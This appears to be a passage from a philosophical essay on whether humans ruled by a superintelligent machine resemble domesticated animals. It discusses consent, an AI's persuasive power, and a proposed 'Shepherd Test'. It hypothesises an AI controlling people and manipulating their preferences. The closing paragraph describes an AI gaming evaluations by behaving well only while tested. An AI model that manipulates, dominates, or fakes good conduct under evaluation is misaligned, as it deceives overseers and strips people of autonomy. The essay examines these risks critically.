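Ines is not domesticated. The machine controls how she lives, but people in her city still choose whom to have children with, and nobody has bred them to depend on the machine. They have lost skills, which good teachers could restore within a generation, whereas a breeder would need many generations to undo the damage breeding has done to pugs. If the machine began choosing which humans had children, their situation would be much closer to that of domesticated animals.

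Ines can also think about her position and form a view of how she would rather live. Cochrane accepts the hen's fence because he thinks most animals lack this ability. Ines has it, so his reasoning supports an objection to the machine's rule.

Ines can say what she objects to, so the machine doesn't have to guess as a hen's keeper does. But *When Autonomy Breaks* reports that Hinton compared a superintelligence to an adult who can talk a three-year-old into almost anything. If the machine were that persuasive, Ines's agreement might be no better evidence than a docile dog's.

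People alive now have a further advantage over animals, because they can refuse dependence before it begins. Their position is roughly that of the first wolves near human camps, as Stephen Budiansky imagined them, except that people can discuss the terms and foresee what might happen to their descendants. Ines never had that chance, and if an earlier generation accepted the machine for her, that generation's consent binds her no more than a wolf's consent binds a dog.

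### Justice and prediction

We can't infer from any of this what a superintelligence would do. Humans have had Henry Salt's arguments for more than a century and still send healthy hens to slaughter. Hinton said in Tenerife that people think they are cleverer than chickens and so don't consider them worthy of rights. A superintelligence might think the same about us, or might never consider justice at all.

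A test of how an AI treats weaker agents might help, but it is difficult to design. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose one, the "Shepherd Test", in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*. They say an AI that passed would recognize the dangers of "domesticating" humans by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy, and would avoid doing so. But under their formula, an AI must score high on controlling weaker agents, using them for its own goals and preserving itself, while showing a bounded amount of care. It must also be able to justify what it does. Many farmers could meet these requirements, including some who send their hens to slaughter.

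Hinton also warned of what he called the "Volkswagen effect", after the company that cheated in emissions tests. An AI that noticed it was being tested might behave well until the test was over. During the test, it could give an excellent argument for letting Ines and her neighbours govern themselves, but refuse to let them do so afterwards.
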